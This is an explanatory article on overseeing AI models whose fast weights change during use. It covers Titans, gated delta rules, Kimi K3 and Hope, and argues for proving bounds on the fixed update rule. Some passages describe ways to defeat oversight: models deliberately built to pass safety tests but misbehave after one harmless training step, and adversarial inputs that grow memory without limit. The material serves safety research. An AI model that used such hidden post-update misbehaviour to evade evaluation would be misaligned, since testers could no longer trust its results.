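# Auditing the learned update rule instead of the changing weights

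## How a model rewrites part of its weights while it runs

Auditing the learned update rule is a proposed way of overseeing AI models that change some of their own weights during use. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns input into output, and in most language models they stay the same until the developer releases a new version. In a newer family of designs, some of the weights change as the model processes text, so two people who start from the same release and type different things soon have models with different weights. The procedure that makes these changes, called the update rule, is learned during training and then stays fixed. Under the proposal, overseers would examine the update rule instead of every set of weights it can produce.

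### Training before release and training during use

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and each weight is one of the multipliers. Training starts from more or less random weights. The developer's software feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and computes the loss, a number that is larger the further the output was from the answer. Language models mostly train on predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their loss is high when they gave a low probability to the token that followed.

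The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To lower the loss, a training step multiplies each entry by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. If the entry is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03.

All of this ordinarily stops before release. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this the static "train then deploy" paradigm in *In-Place Test-Time Training*. A conversation can still influence such a model, because the earlier text remains part of the input. Transformers, the standard design, handle that text with attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the input's length, and very long inputs require a lot of it.

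To avoid keeping every past token, some models compress the past into a small neural network of fixed size. This network's weights are called fast weights because they change as the model reads text. The model's other weights, called slow weights, are set during training and then stay fixed. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced layers of this kind that use ordinary gradient descent as the update rule. For each token, the layer computes a loss for the small network and moves the fast weights against the gradient. The paper calls this test-time training because "test time" is the field's term for the period when a finished model is in use.

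Such a model has two training processes, one inside the other. The inner loop updates the fast weights token by token. The outer loop is the usual training before release, and it sets the slow weights. The inner loop also runs during this training, so the fast weights change as the model reads a text, and its predictions depend on those changes. The software then traces the prediction loss back through all the changes to the slow weights, which requires taking gradients of gradients, a technique from meta-learning research. The fast weights reset with each text, so the outer loop does not fill them with facts. It adjusts the slow weights until the updates to the fast weights help the model predict text. After release, only the inner loop continues.

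### The memory in Titans

The clearest example is Titans, a design from Google Research that appeared at the turn of 2025. It combines attention over a limited stretch of recent text, a set of fixed vectors that hold knowledge about the task, and a long-term memory (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025). Only the long-term memory changes its weights during use.

The memory, M, is a small network that takes in one vector, a key, and returns another, a value. For each token the model computes a key k_t and a value v_t by multiplying the token's vector x_t by two matrices of slow weights, W_K and W_V. (The subscript t counts tokens.) The memory's loss is the squared distance between what it returns for the key and the value it should have returned:

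ℓ = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

The update rule then has two lines:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The term ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's weights, taken at the memory's state just before the write. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient surprise, by analogy with the finding that people remember events that violate their expectations. It is large when the memory's answer was far from the target and zero when the answer was exactly right. The inner loop's learning rate, θ_t, scales the surprise before it reaches the memory.

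S_t is the amount to add to the memory. Its first term carries over a share η_t of the previous amount, which is called momentum in training software. The designers included it because a striking passage may be worth storing in full, while the gradient can shrink to almost nothing after the first few tokens. When η_t is near 1, the earlier surprise continues to affect what is written for a while. When η_t is near 0, for instance because the subject has changed, the earlier surprise drops out at once. The decay, α_t, is the fraction of the old memory to erase before adding S_t, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

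To read from the memory, the model multiplies the token's vector by a third matrix, W_Q, to get a query, then runs the memory on that query without changing the memory's weights.

θ_t, η_t and α_t are gates, numbers that the model computes afresh from each token. To gate the learning rate in their own layers, Sun and colleagues multiply a vector of slow weights entry by entry with the token's vector and add up the products. They squash the sum into the range from 0 to 1 and multiply it by a fixed base rate, which is 1 for a memory consisting of a single matrix and 0.1 for a two-layer network. The slow weights never change after training, but the gate's output differs from token to token.

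*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) adapts the design to decision-making tasks and describes a single function, containing only slow weights, that turns the token into the three gates, the key, the value and the query. The outer loop therefore learns what to store (through W_K and W_V), how strongly to store it, how long the effect of a surprise lasts and how fast old contents fade. In Waide and Lieck's system, it also learns the memory's initial state. The designers choose the rest by hand, including the squared loss and the form of the two lines above. A few later architectures move some of the gates into the part that changes, which complicates auditing.

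Computing each gradient from the state left by the previous token forces the hardware to process one token at a time. Titans and the layers of Sun and colleagues therefore alter the rule slightly. They process tokens in chunks and measure the surprise of every token in a chunk against the memory as it stood when the chunk began. Sun and colleagues used chunks of 16 tokens. In their 125-million-parameter test model, going from one chunk for the whole text to chunks of 16 cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.05 to 12.35. Adding the learned gate on the learning rate lowered it further to 11.99.

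### One write in single numbers

If the memory is a single weight M, then M(k) is M times k, and the update rule becomes simple arithmetic. In this example, M is 0.5, the key and target value are both 1, the learning rate θ is 0.1, the decay α is 0.01, and there is no momentum. The memory returns 0.5, so the error is −0.5. The gradient of the squared error is twice the error times the key, which is −1. Multiplying the gradient by −θ gives the amount to add, −0.1 × −1 = 0.1. Decay reduces the old weight to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the new weight is 0.495 + 0.1 = 0.595.

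Now let the target be 5. The error is −4.5 and the gradient −9, so the rule adds 0.9 and the memory ends at 1.395. An error nine times as large produced an addition nine times as large. Surprise scales the write; there is no threshold below which the memory stays as it was and above which it records the input. Even a perfectly predicted token leaves a mark, because the decay still applies:

| Target | Learning rate θ | Gradient | Memory after the write |
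|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −9 | 1.395 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −9 | 0.585 |

In the last row the target is again 5, but the gate has set the learning rate to a tenth its former value, so the write is smaller than the one for a target of 1. A surprising input therefore does not always produce a large write, because the size of the write depends on the product of surprise and gate. An auditor who looked at only one of them could be badly wrong about the other.

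Momentum adds a delay. Take the memory at 1.395, with the amount 0.9 from the previous step, and let the next token be one that the memory predicts exactly. Its gradient is zero. If η is 0.5, the rule still carries over 0.45, and the memory goes to 0.99 × 1.395 + 0.45, or about 1.83. The second token contributed no surprise at all, yet the memory moved almost as far as at many an ordinary write, in the direction that the first token had set. (Some papers leave out the factor of 2 in the gradient, as Behrouz and colleagues do in one of their derivations. That halves the additions for the same θ and changes nothing else.)

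Real keys and values are vectors, often with a few hundred entries. If the memory is a single matrix, a write for one key changes the output for similar keys in proportion to their similarity. The output for a perpendicular key changes only through decay. If the memory has two or more layers, the effect of a write has no such simple description because the layers interact. Behrouz and colleagues still prefer the deeper version because it performs better. Waide and Lieck read those experiments as showing that a second layer helps a good deal and a third or fourth only a little.

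### From fast weight programmers to gated delta rules

The idea is much older than Titans. Behrouz and colleagues trace it to the fast weight programs that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1992, in which a network writes into a second set of weights that serves as memory. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) credits an even older part of the idea, the delta rule, to Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's work in 1960.

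The delta rule fixes a flaw in the simplest way of writing to memory, which adds each new key and value to what is already there. If a model stores the value 1 and then the value 5 under the same key, an additive memory returns 6. The delta rule first computes what the memory currently returns for that key, then adds only the difference between that and the new value. At full strength, this makes the memory return 5. Linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that uses less compute, writes additively, and long texts exceed its memory's capacity.

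Test-time training describes these rules in a single framework. Sun and colleagues proved that their layer reduces to linear attention when the memory is a single matrix starting at zero, the learning rate is one half, and every gradient is computed at the starting state. The additive rule is flawed because a gradient computed at the empty starting state cannot take account of anything stored since. The delta rule avoids this by taking a gradient step on the squared error from the current state. Researchers disagree about whether these layers work by memorizing pairs of keys and values, and some at NVIDIA doubt it, but the arithmetic of the write is the same either way.

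The version that has spread furthest is the gated delta rule, which adds decay. Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh proposed it in 2024 under the name Gated DeltaNet. With r_t for the fraction of the old memory that survives and β_t for the strength of the write, both of them gates between 0 and 1, the rule is

M_t = r_t M_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − r_t M_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The last factor, k_tᵀ, is the key turned on its side, so that the product has the shape of the memory matrix. Papers on this rule usually write α for the fraction of the memory kept, whereas in Titans α is the fraction erased. The rule is otherwise close to the Titans rule, except that it has no momentum and computes the error after the decay instead of before it. In single numbers, with r at 0.99 and β at 0.2 (to make up for the missing factor of 2), a memory of 0.5 becomes 0.596 for a target of 1 and 1.396 for a target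 of 5. The Titans rule gives 0.595 and 1.395.

Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refines the decay in Gated DeltaNet, which has one surviving fraction for the whole matrix. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the Kimi version has a separate fraction for each channel, or dimension of the key, so some dimensions can hold their contents while others fade quickly. A single number still sets the strength of the write.

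### Which systems do this by December 2026

Publicly reported Titans models have stayed small. Behrouz and colleagues tested four sizes from 170 million to 760 million parameters (another word for weights), trained the largest on 30 billion tokens, and reported that Titans could handle inputs of more than two million tokens. Sun and colleagues tested their own models at up to 1.3 billion parameters.

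Feng and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, reached 4 billion parameters in a different way, by adapting Alibaba's existing Qwen3-4B-Base model. They turned one matrix in each adapted block into fast weights. After some further training, the model handled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens better than before. The loss favors memory outputs that point in the same direction as the target, and its gradient does not depend on the current fast weights. A repeated input therefore produces the same addition each time, however well the memory already handles it. The update does not use surprise in the Titans sense, so an auditor cannot assume that every design of this family writes less as its memory gets better.

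Gated delta rules have been used at much larger scale, in models that anyone can download. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, in September 2025. According to vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running models, Qwen3-Next interleaves layers of Gated DeltaNet with layers of full attention. The next month, Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that uses Kimi Delta Attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kimi Linear* that it beat full attention under the same training recipe, with up to six times the output speed on million-token inputs.

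For a while it was unclear whether the approach would work well at scale. Qwen3-Next did worse than a much smaller model from the same company, though it had also trained on less than half as much text (Marie, 2026, *Qwen3.5*). Marie thinks Qwen3.5, from February 2026, settled the question. That model uses Gated DeltaNet and has 397 billion parameters (Digital Watch, *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*).

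The largest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear and, as of July, by far the biggest open-weight model. SemiAnalysis lists ordinary attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, which leaves roughly three quarters of the layers to Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi (2026) announced that the model was immediately available on its website, in its apps and to outside developers, and ranked it behind only the strongest proprietary models. In November, Yandex released *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter model that also combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention.

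K3 limits the gate that sets what fraction of each channel survives a step of decay. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the logarithm of this fraction cannot go below −5. If that is a natural logarithm, at least about 0.7 per cent of each channel survives any one step. In Kimi Linear the fraction could come arbitrarily close to zero. Moonshot added the limit for numerical convenience on the chips. It caps how much a step can erase but does not force old contents to fade.

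Engineers seldom call the changing matrix in these models "weights". SGLang, another project for running models, describes a fixed-size recurrent state "overwritten in place". The choice of word makes little difference to the mathematics, since Behrouz and colleagues point out that a matrix memory updated on this loss is a linear model being trained. Some readers will still feel that a model with such a state is not rewriting itself in any interesting sense, and the changes are limited to part of the model. In K3 the fast weights are matrices inside particular layers, while the trillions of slow weights around them stay as released. The download contains only the slow weights, because the fast ones are created when the model runs.

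These weight changes also tend not to last. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, find that weight updates made during use persist for a session, whereas changes to the prompts, tools and stored notes around a model can accumulate indefinitely. Waide and Lieck reset their memory to its learned starting state at the beginning of every episode. Commercial services keep some fast weights longer for speed. When many requests open with the same passage, a server can process it once, then store and reuse the result. For a layer of Kimi Delta Attention, that result has to include the fast weights from the end of the passage. Kimi reports that more than 90 per cent of the input in coding work on its own service comes from such a store. The stored weights can outlast the session that produced them, but they depend only on the shared passage, and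 only requests that open with that passage receive them.

If a model instead carried changes to its weights from one user's session into the next, its weights would depend on a history that no single conversation reveals. It is an open question whether any company runs such a model. Kimi's announcement doesn't describe one, and Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders can see only the work that the leading laboratories publish.

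## The case for auditing the rule, and which parts have to stay fixed

Developers and government testers examine a model before release and rely on the results afterwards. This works only if the model stays the same after testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the following months, many users object to its refusals, most of them for honest reasons, and the assistant learns to comply more often. The refusal test results then no longer describe how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

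Chan says in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that repeating the tests after every change would cost too much with present methods. In one of Chan's scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies runs its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce about 263 million versions a year.

Fast weights change even more quickly. A model that updates them after every 64 tokens goes through 15,625 weight states in a million-token session, and those are only the states for one text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³²⁰ possible first chunks of 64. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but almost any two would produce different fast weights.

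### One rule behind every state

All these states have a common origin. Write M_0 for the fast weights at the start, x_t for the input at step t and U for the update rule. Then

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, x_t)

and nothing else enters. (In a design with momentum, the running amount S_t counts as part of the state.) An auditor who wants to show that every state has some property therefore needs two proofs. One is that M_0 has the property. The other is that whenever a state has it, the rule turns that state into another that has it too, whatever the input. The property then passes from M_0 to M_1, from M_1 to M_2, and so on for as long as the session lasts. Mathematicians call this induction.

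Suppose the memory is a single number, and each write keeps nine tenths of the old value and adds or subtracts at most 1. If the memory starts between −10 and 10, then after one write it is at most 9 + 1 = 10 from zero, so it can never leave that range. This one calculation covers all 10³²⁰ possible first chunks and anything that follows them.

The logic is sound, but it is hard to prove that the limit holds "whatever the input". If the auditor has only run the rule on a million texts and seen it add at most 1 each time, it may still add 3 on the next text, and the induction would fail. Good average behavior doesn't help, because an attacker will look for the exceptional text. The proof has to cover every vector that can reach the memory. In practice, this usually means that the design itself caps the write, for example by using a function that squashes a gate into the range from 0 to 1.

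More questioning of the finished model cannot replace such a proof. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no amount of questioning can establish how a model will behave after even one update to its weights. Different weights can give the same answers and still learn differently. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will multiply everything by 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, so no question can tell the two versions apart. After one training step toward the answer 7 for the input 1, at a learning rate of 0.01, the first version multiplies by about 6.26 and the second by about 6.74.

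Bakman and colleagues also trained language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. They built this flaw in deliberately, so the experiments show that it can exist but not how common it is.

Their theorem applies only loosely to fast weights. A Titans model updates its fast weights as it processes the tester's text, so a long test already includes many updates, but the test covers only the texts the tester tried.

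### Limits on writes, on weights and on behavior

An audit might establish a write bound, a state bound or a behavior bound. A write bound limits how much one write can change the fast weights. A state bound limits where the fast weights can end up after any sequence of inputs. Overseers ultimately want a behavior bound, which limits what the model can do in any state the rule can reach.

Limiting the size of each write does not by itself limit how far the memory can move. If each write moves a single-number memory by at most 1 and nothing decays, after 15,625 writes the memory can be 15,625 away from where it started. In the earlier example, decay kept it within 10 under the same limit on each write.

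Designers could also cap the combined size of all steps, which *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes for agents that change their own learning procedure. The cap limits the gap between how well the agent does on the data it learned from and how well it does on new data. However, a memory meant to serve for millions of tokens would eventually reach the cap, and would then have to stop changing or be given a new one.

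It is harder to get from a bound on the state to a bound on behavior, as an experiment with ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) illustrates. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models whose files store each weight as a 4-bit code, with a whole interval of values rounding to the same code. The method writes each weight as the stored value plus a margin times a function that always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push the weight out of its interval. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives back the released file bit for bit.

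Models learned 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of real facts without any weight leaving its interval. But keeping every weight inside its interval doesn't guarantee a working model. In one test the researchers took an update that had already gone badly wrong and moved each weight to the nearest value inside its interval. The resulting model had a perplexity of 2.1 million, compared with 11 to 29 for the released weights, depending on the text. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that tests of the released model carry over to the updated one. They do promise that an operator can always get the tested version back.

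Even the state bound did not hold perfectly. In each of two long runs that had pushed the weights up against the edges of their intervals, one weight in 1.4 billion fell outside. The guarantee also fails if the chip's number format is too coarse for the margins. A proof about an update rule therefore has to cover the computer's arithmetic as well as the equations.

### Who has argued for something like this

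Nobody seems to have made the whole case for auditing the update rule instead of the changing weights. Its parts come from people who approached the problem in different ways, most of whom had a slightly different goal.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to be evaluated again if it moved too far. The operator would enforce this state bound by measuring the model, whereas an audit of the rule would prove the bound in advance. The initiative also suggests separating the components that carry safety behavior from those that learn, though it considers none of these ideas fully developed. It thinks auditors would still need continuous access to the model's current weights, as well as to its update dynamics and what it learned from.

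Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects that if models develop through use, there will be at least as many models as users. Regulators might then examine individual copies, or they might regulate how developers let models change. The second option is close to auditing the rule, and it avoids the privacy concerns that come with constantly monitoring each person's copy. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether regulation can permit some kinds of change and forbid others.

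Wilf-Townsend also worries that learning in use shifts control from laboratories, which understand their models, to users, who mostly don't. An insurance agent could unintentionally make a fair model discriminatory, and it is unclear who should be liable. Auditing the rule would address part of this worry, because the developer still decides how the text a user chooses can change the weights, and can reasonably be asked to justify that decision.

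Some writers on AI safety would limit what a model may modify as it learns in use, in addition to monitoring it and studying incidents. Writers in this field also distinguish bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can move a model arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. A state bound is one way to make "bounded" precise for fast weights, though the In-Cell experiment is a warning that a small change in weights can cause a large change in behavior.

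Bakman and colleagues come closest to defending audits of the update rule. In a two-page summary of their paper, they conclude that certification requires examining the weights, the update rule or the behavior after updates, but they don't argue that examining the rule alone is enough.

### The comparison with stored context

Ordinary transformers are a partial precedent for not inspecting every state. They keep a key and a value for every past token, and Behrouz and colleagues treat this store as a memory that grows by appending, without compression. Over a million tokens it passes through a million states, and no regulator asks to inspect them. *Nested Learning* (2025), by the group that designed Titans, classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt, because in both cases the acquired knowledge disappears with the context. If that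 is right, it seems inconsistent to demand an inspection of every state in test-time training but none in an ordinary transformer.

Other researchers classify systems differently. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* separates systems that write to an external store from systems whose parameters change after release and stay changed across sessions, and it puts test-time training in the second group. That classification fits designs that carry their fast weights across sessions, but it is a poor fit for those that reset them. Chan counts even in-context learning as a weak form of continual learning and includes it among the current sources of trouble.

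If fast weights reset, the precedent is a fair argument for treating them no more strictly than stored context, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that an auditor can prove something about every state. Developers can't inspect every state of a transformer's stored context, so they test behavior on a sample of prompts. That sample misses some contexts, such as a long conversation in which a user talks the model out of its safety training. Developers therefore accept unproved behavior in most contexts.

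Attention also has a built-in limit on the size of its output, which fast weights lack. It returns a weighted average of the stored values, with positive weights that add up to 1, so the output can't be larger than the largest stored value, however long the text is. A matrix memory returns the matrix times the query, so its output can grow if the matrix grows.

Harmful content is also harder to remove from fast weights than from a transformer's context. An operator can delete a harmful passage from the context and have the model process the rest again. The same works for fast weights if the operator has kept the text, because the rule can rebuild the memory from M_0 without the passage. Subtracting a single write from the finished memory does not work in general, since later writes depended on what it had stored. If the text is gone, the operator would have to change the weights directly,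 which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares to brain surgery and which nobody knows how to do reliably.

### What each design keeps fixed

The case for auditing the rule assumes that the rule stays fixed while the model runs. This holds in Titans, where only the memory and its momentum change.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, change more of the network with a simpler rule. Their TTT-E2E is a transformer whose attention reaches back 8,000 tokens. Each of its blocks contains an MLP, a small network that processes one token at a time. As the model reads a text, it keeps training an MLP in each of the last quarter of its blocks, taking one gradient descent step about every thousand tokens on the same next-token loss as in training. The rest of the network stays fixed, partly because updating the attention layers made training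 unstable.

Each changing MLP in TTT-E2E has a fixed twin, meant as "safe" storage for knowledge from training. The twin keeps its contents, but it can't stop the changing MLP from affecting the output. The update rule has no gates to study, but it is harder to analyze than that suggests, because each gradient runs back from the model's final prediction through the whole top quarter of the network. In Titans, the gradient comes from a squared error and runs only through a small memory.

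An older method continues ordinary training on whatever the model reads. Mikolov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2010, according to *Dynamic Evaluation*, an entry on Gwern Branwen's website. A company could use this method on its users' data. The rule would then be a standard training algorithm, which can change any weight the engineers leave open to it, including those that produce refusals. Tandon and colleagues also point out that ordinary training takes no account of later updates, so there is little guarantee that the updated model will predict well.

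SEAL, which MIT researchers presented in 2025, has a model write its own training examples. The model restates a new passage or draws out its implications, and software then fine-tunes the model on that text. Earlier reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing examples that improved its performance after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning software stays the same, but fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses to write its training examples.

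Hope, the architecture that *Nested Learning* introduces, rewrites much of its own rule by design. Where Titans uses slow weights to compute the key, the value and the gates, Hope has a small memory for each:

k_t = M^k(x_t), v_t = M^v(x_t), η_t = M^η(x_t), α_t = M^α(x_t)

Here η is the learning rate and α is the fraction of the memory to keep, which differs from the notation in Titans. As the model reads, it updates all of these memories along with the one that stores the content, and each memory also generates its own target for the update. Only the query matrix stays fixed. A chain of MLPs follows these memories, and each MLP updates on its own schedule.

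| Design | What changes in use | What stays fixed | What resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Stored keys and values | All weights | The store, with each new context |
| Titans | Long-term memory and its momentum | Matrices for keys, values and queries; weights behind the gates | The memory, when the context ends |
| TTT-E2E | One MLP in each of the last quarter of blocks | Attention, earlier blocks, the twin MLPs, the training loss | The changing MLPs, with each new text |
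| Hope | Memories for content, keys, values, learning rate and retention; the chain of MLPs | Matrix for queries, form of the update, schedules | In one variant, each MLP at the end of its context |
| Fine-tuning on user data | Any weights the operator opens to training | Training algorithm and its settings | Nothing, unless the operator restores the old weights |
| SEAL | The model's weights, including those that write the examples | Fine-tuning software | Nothing, unless the operator restores the old weights |

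### When the rule rewrites itself

Whether Hope has a fixed rule depends on what counts as part of the rule. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies components by their function, not by the kind of file that holds them. By that test, the memories that set Hope's learning rate and retention belong to the update mechanism. The paper also requires anyone who claims to have improved such a mechanism to test whether oversight still works for the updates that the revised version makes. Hope revises its mechanism at every chunk, so applying this standard literally would require the thousands of inspections that auditing the rule was meant to avoid.

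*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Research on continual learning usually treats the learning mechanism as fixed or externally controlled, but once a system can alter that mechanism, the mechanism needs its own safety analysis. Approving each permitted rule individually would not be enough. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, an agent that picks among update rules can overfit its choice to limited evidence and get worse in the long run, even if every rule on the list is valid.

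The induction can be rescued by counting all of Hope's memories as the state, because the procedure that updates them together is fixed. But the auditor then knows much less about the gates. The auditor can work out what a gate in Titans will do by examining the slow weights behind it, but in Hope those weights could become almost anything, so the auditor can rely only on limits that the designers wrote into the fixed procedure.

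Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, wrote such limits into a version of Hope for images. Their memories are matrices, and each update amounts to a multiplication:

M_t = M_{t−1} T_t, with T_t = α_t I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ − η_t (k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. If T_t can stretch the memory, a series of updates may stretch it without limit. For example, suppose every quantity is a single number, with key 1, value −1, retention 0.9 and learning rate 1. Then T_t is 0.9 − 1 − 2 = −2.1, so one update more than doubles the memory and flips its sign. The stretched memories then produce the next keys, values and gates, which can make the following update worse.

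To prevent this, Peng and colleagues hold the length of the key to at most 1 and reduce the learning rate whenever necessary. The reduction keeps the size of the first two terms together at or below α, and the size of the last term below 1 − α. The total is therefore less than 1, and no memory can grow at any token. In the example, the learning rate drops to 0.05 and T becomes 0.75. (If the model works in chunks, the proof compares each state with the memory at the start of its chunk.)

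So even a rule that rewrites itself can have a state bound that holds for all inputs. The bound would hold whatever weights the model learned, including malicious ones. The cap on the last term was also needed in practice, because without it the computation broke down early in training. Removing the other cap changed nothing measurable, because it almost never took effect. The proof can't distinguish a good memory from a bad one of the same size, or predict which images the model will get wrong.

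Designers could also freeze the gates, which reduced accuracy only slightly in the one available comparison. In a version of the image model with 22 million weights, the full design classified 82.3 per cent of the images in a standard test correctly. It scored 82.0 when the learning-rate and retention memories stayed fixed during use, and 81.7 when the key and value memories did too. A developer who froze all four to make the rule auditable would therefore have lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The loss could be quite different in a large language model reading a million tokens.

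### Inputs that earlier writes have shaped

Even a completely frozen rule may receive inputs that its own earlier writes have influenced. In one Titans variant, called memory as a context, the model cuts the text into segments. Before processing a segment it reads from the memory, puts what it has read in front of the segment, and runs attention over both. The output of the attention, y_t, is what the rule then writes:

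h_t = M_{t−1}(q_t)

y_t = Attention(p, h_t, segment t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, y_t)

Here h_t is what the model read, and p is the set of fixed vectors that hold knowledge about the task. Behrouz and colleagues designed this loop so that attention can pick out what is worth storing. But a false statement early in a document could also affect how the model represents later passages, and the memory would store those altered representations.

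Another Titans variant feeds the text to the memory directly, which removes the loop within a layer. The loop returns when a model stacks many such layers, because each layer works on the output of those below it. In Kimi K3, for example, nearly every memory receives inputs that other memories have shaped. The loop can also run through the model's own answers, as in TTT-E2E, which trains on the text it generates once there is enough to fill a batch.

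A proof that covers every possible input vector still holds, since it already covers the altered inputs. Tests may miss them. If an auditor gathers typical inputs by running short texts through a freshly started model, the sample covers only the first few writes of a session, and the inputs at the ten-thousandth write may look quite different. A proof can have the same weakness if it assumes that inputs stay moderate in size because ordinary text produces moderate ones. If the memory can enlarge the vectors that later reach it, that assumption may fail in long sessions, which are what these models are built for.

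The induction also depends on the starting state. A server may start a session from the stored fast weights of a shared opening passage instead of from M_0. If the same rule produced those weights, the induction still holds, because they are one of the states it already covers. It fails if the weights come from an earlier release with a different rule.

How often an auditor would have to redo a proof depends on what the proof relies on. The VisionHOPE proof relies only on the form of the update and its caps, so it still holds after any retraining of the slow weights. A proof that relies on the particular numbers in W_K or in the weights behind a gate has to be redone for each release. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor, a company that makes coding assistants, updates one of its models several times a day. At that pace, software would have to redo the proof.

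## Calculating how much the rule can write

The induction requires a limit on how far the fast weights can move, which takes only a few lines of algebra to derive for the simplest memories. The limits derived below for Titans-style rules are unpublished but can be checked by hand. Published work on gated delta rules reaches similar limits and also shows that a small change to a rule can remove them.

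### A memory with one matrix and no momentum

Let ‖M‖, the size of the memory, be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A query of length 1 then retrieves a vector no longer than ‖M‖. Suppose that every key has length 1 and that no value is longer than V. Titans meets the condition on keys because Behrouz and colleagues scale them to length 1. In the delta-rule model that *Muir* (2026) analyzes, values enter the memory unnormalized, so a designer has to cap their length or calculate the greatest length that the slow weights allow.

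The gradient of the squared error is 2(M_{t−1}k − v)kᵀ. Without momentum, the Titans rule becomes

M_t = M_{t−1}[(1 − α)I − 2θ k kᵀ] + 2θ v kᵀ

The bracket multiplies old content by 1 − α in every direction perpendicular to the key, and by 1 − α − 2θ along the key. (*MIRA* (2026) derives the matching pair of factors for Gated DeltaNet.) If θ is at most 1 − α, neither factor exceeds 1 − α in size. The last term has size at most 2θV, so

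‖M_t‖ ≤ (1 − α)‖M_{t−1}‖ + 2θV

Now let the gates vary from token to token, with θ never above θ_max and α never below α_min. A memory that starts inside the limit

L = 2θ_max V / α_min

stays inside it. At the limit, decay removes at least α_min L, which is exactly the most that a write can add. With 2θ = 0.1 and V = 1, L is 10 if the minimum decay is 0.01, and 100 if it is 0.001.

A bound on the memory's size also bounds how much one write can change it. One write erases at most α‖M‖ and adds at most 2θ(‖M‖ + V). For a memory of size 10, with α at 0.01, 2θ at 0.1 and V at 1, the total change is at most 1.2. But the decay gate α in Titans can reach 1, so a single token can make a far larger change by erasing the whole memory.

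Without decay, the memory's size has no limit. An attacker can choose each key to be perpendicular to what the memory already holds. The memory then returns zero, so the rule subtracts nothing and adds the full 2θV in a perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, each write increases the squared size by (2θV)², so after t writes an initially empty memory has size 2θV√t. With the same numbers, that is 10 after 10,000 writes and 100 after a million. Two dimensions are enough, since the attacker can keep turning the key to stay perpendicular to the growing total.

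### How much decay is enough

A learned gate has no minimum of its own. Behrouz and colleagues want α to be able to approach zero so that the model can store something new without disturbing what it already stores. The designer therefore has to set a minimum, for instance by adding a constant to the gate's output. Engineers who build adaptive controllers add a similar "leakage" term.

An average measured on ordinary text doesn't limit how much the rule can write. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* reports write strengths averaging around 0.5 in models of several widths, which is useful for tuning but doesn't rule out extreme values. Similarly, a decay gate that averages 0.01 over a million tokens could erase nothing for the first 990,000 and everything at each of the last 10,000. During the first stretch, the perpendicular keys would take the memory to a size of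 99.5, about ten times the limit guaranteed by a gate that never falls below 0.01.

The limit L is also much too pessimistic, because it assumes that every write points the same way as the whole of the memory. The gated delta rule allows a sharper calculation. It first shrinks the memory to rM, then changes only the part along the key, from a = rMk to (1 − β)a + βv. Whatever a is, this raises the squared size by at most βV²/(2 − β). So

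‖M_t‖² ≤ r²‖M_{t−1}‖² + βV²/(2 − β)

and the limit becomes V√(β / ((2 − β)(1 − r²))), where r is now the largest fraction that the gate can keep. The table compares the two limits for β = 0.1 and V = 1.

| Minimum decay per token | Simple limit | Sharper limit | Tokens until half the contents fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.6 | 69 |
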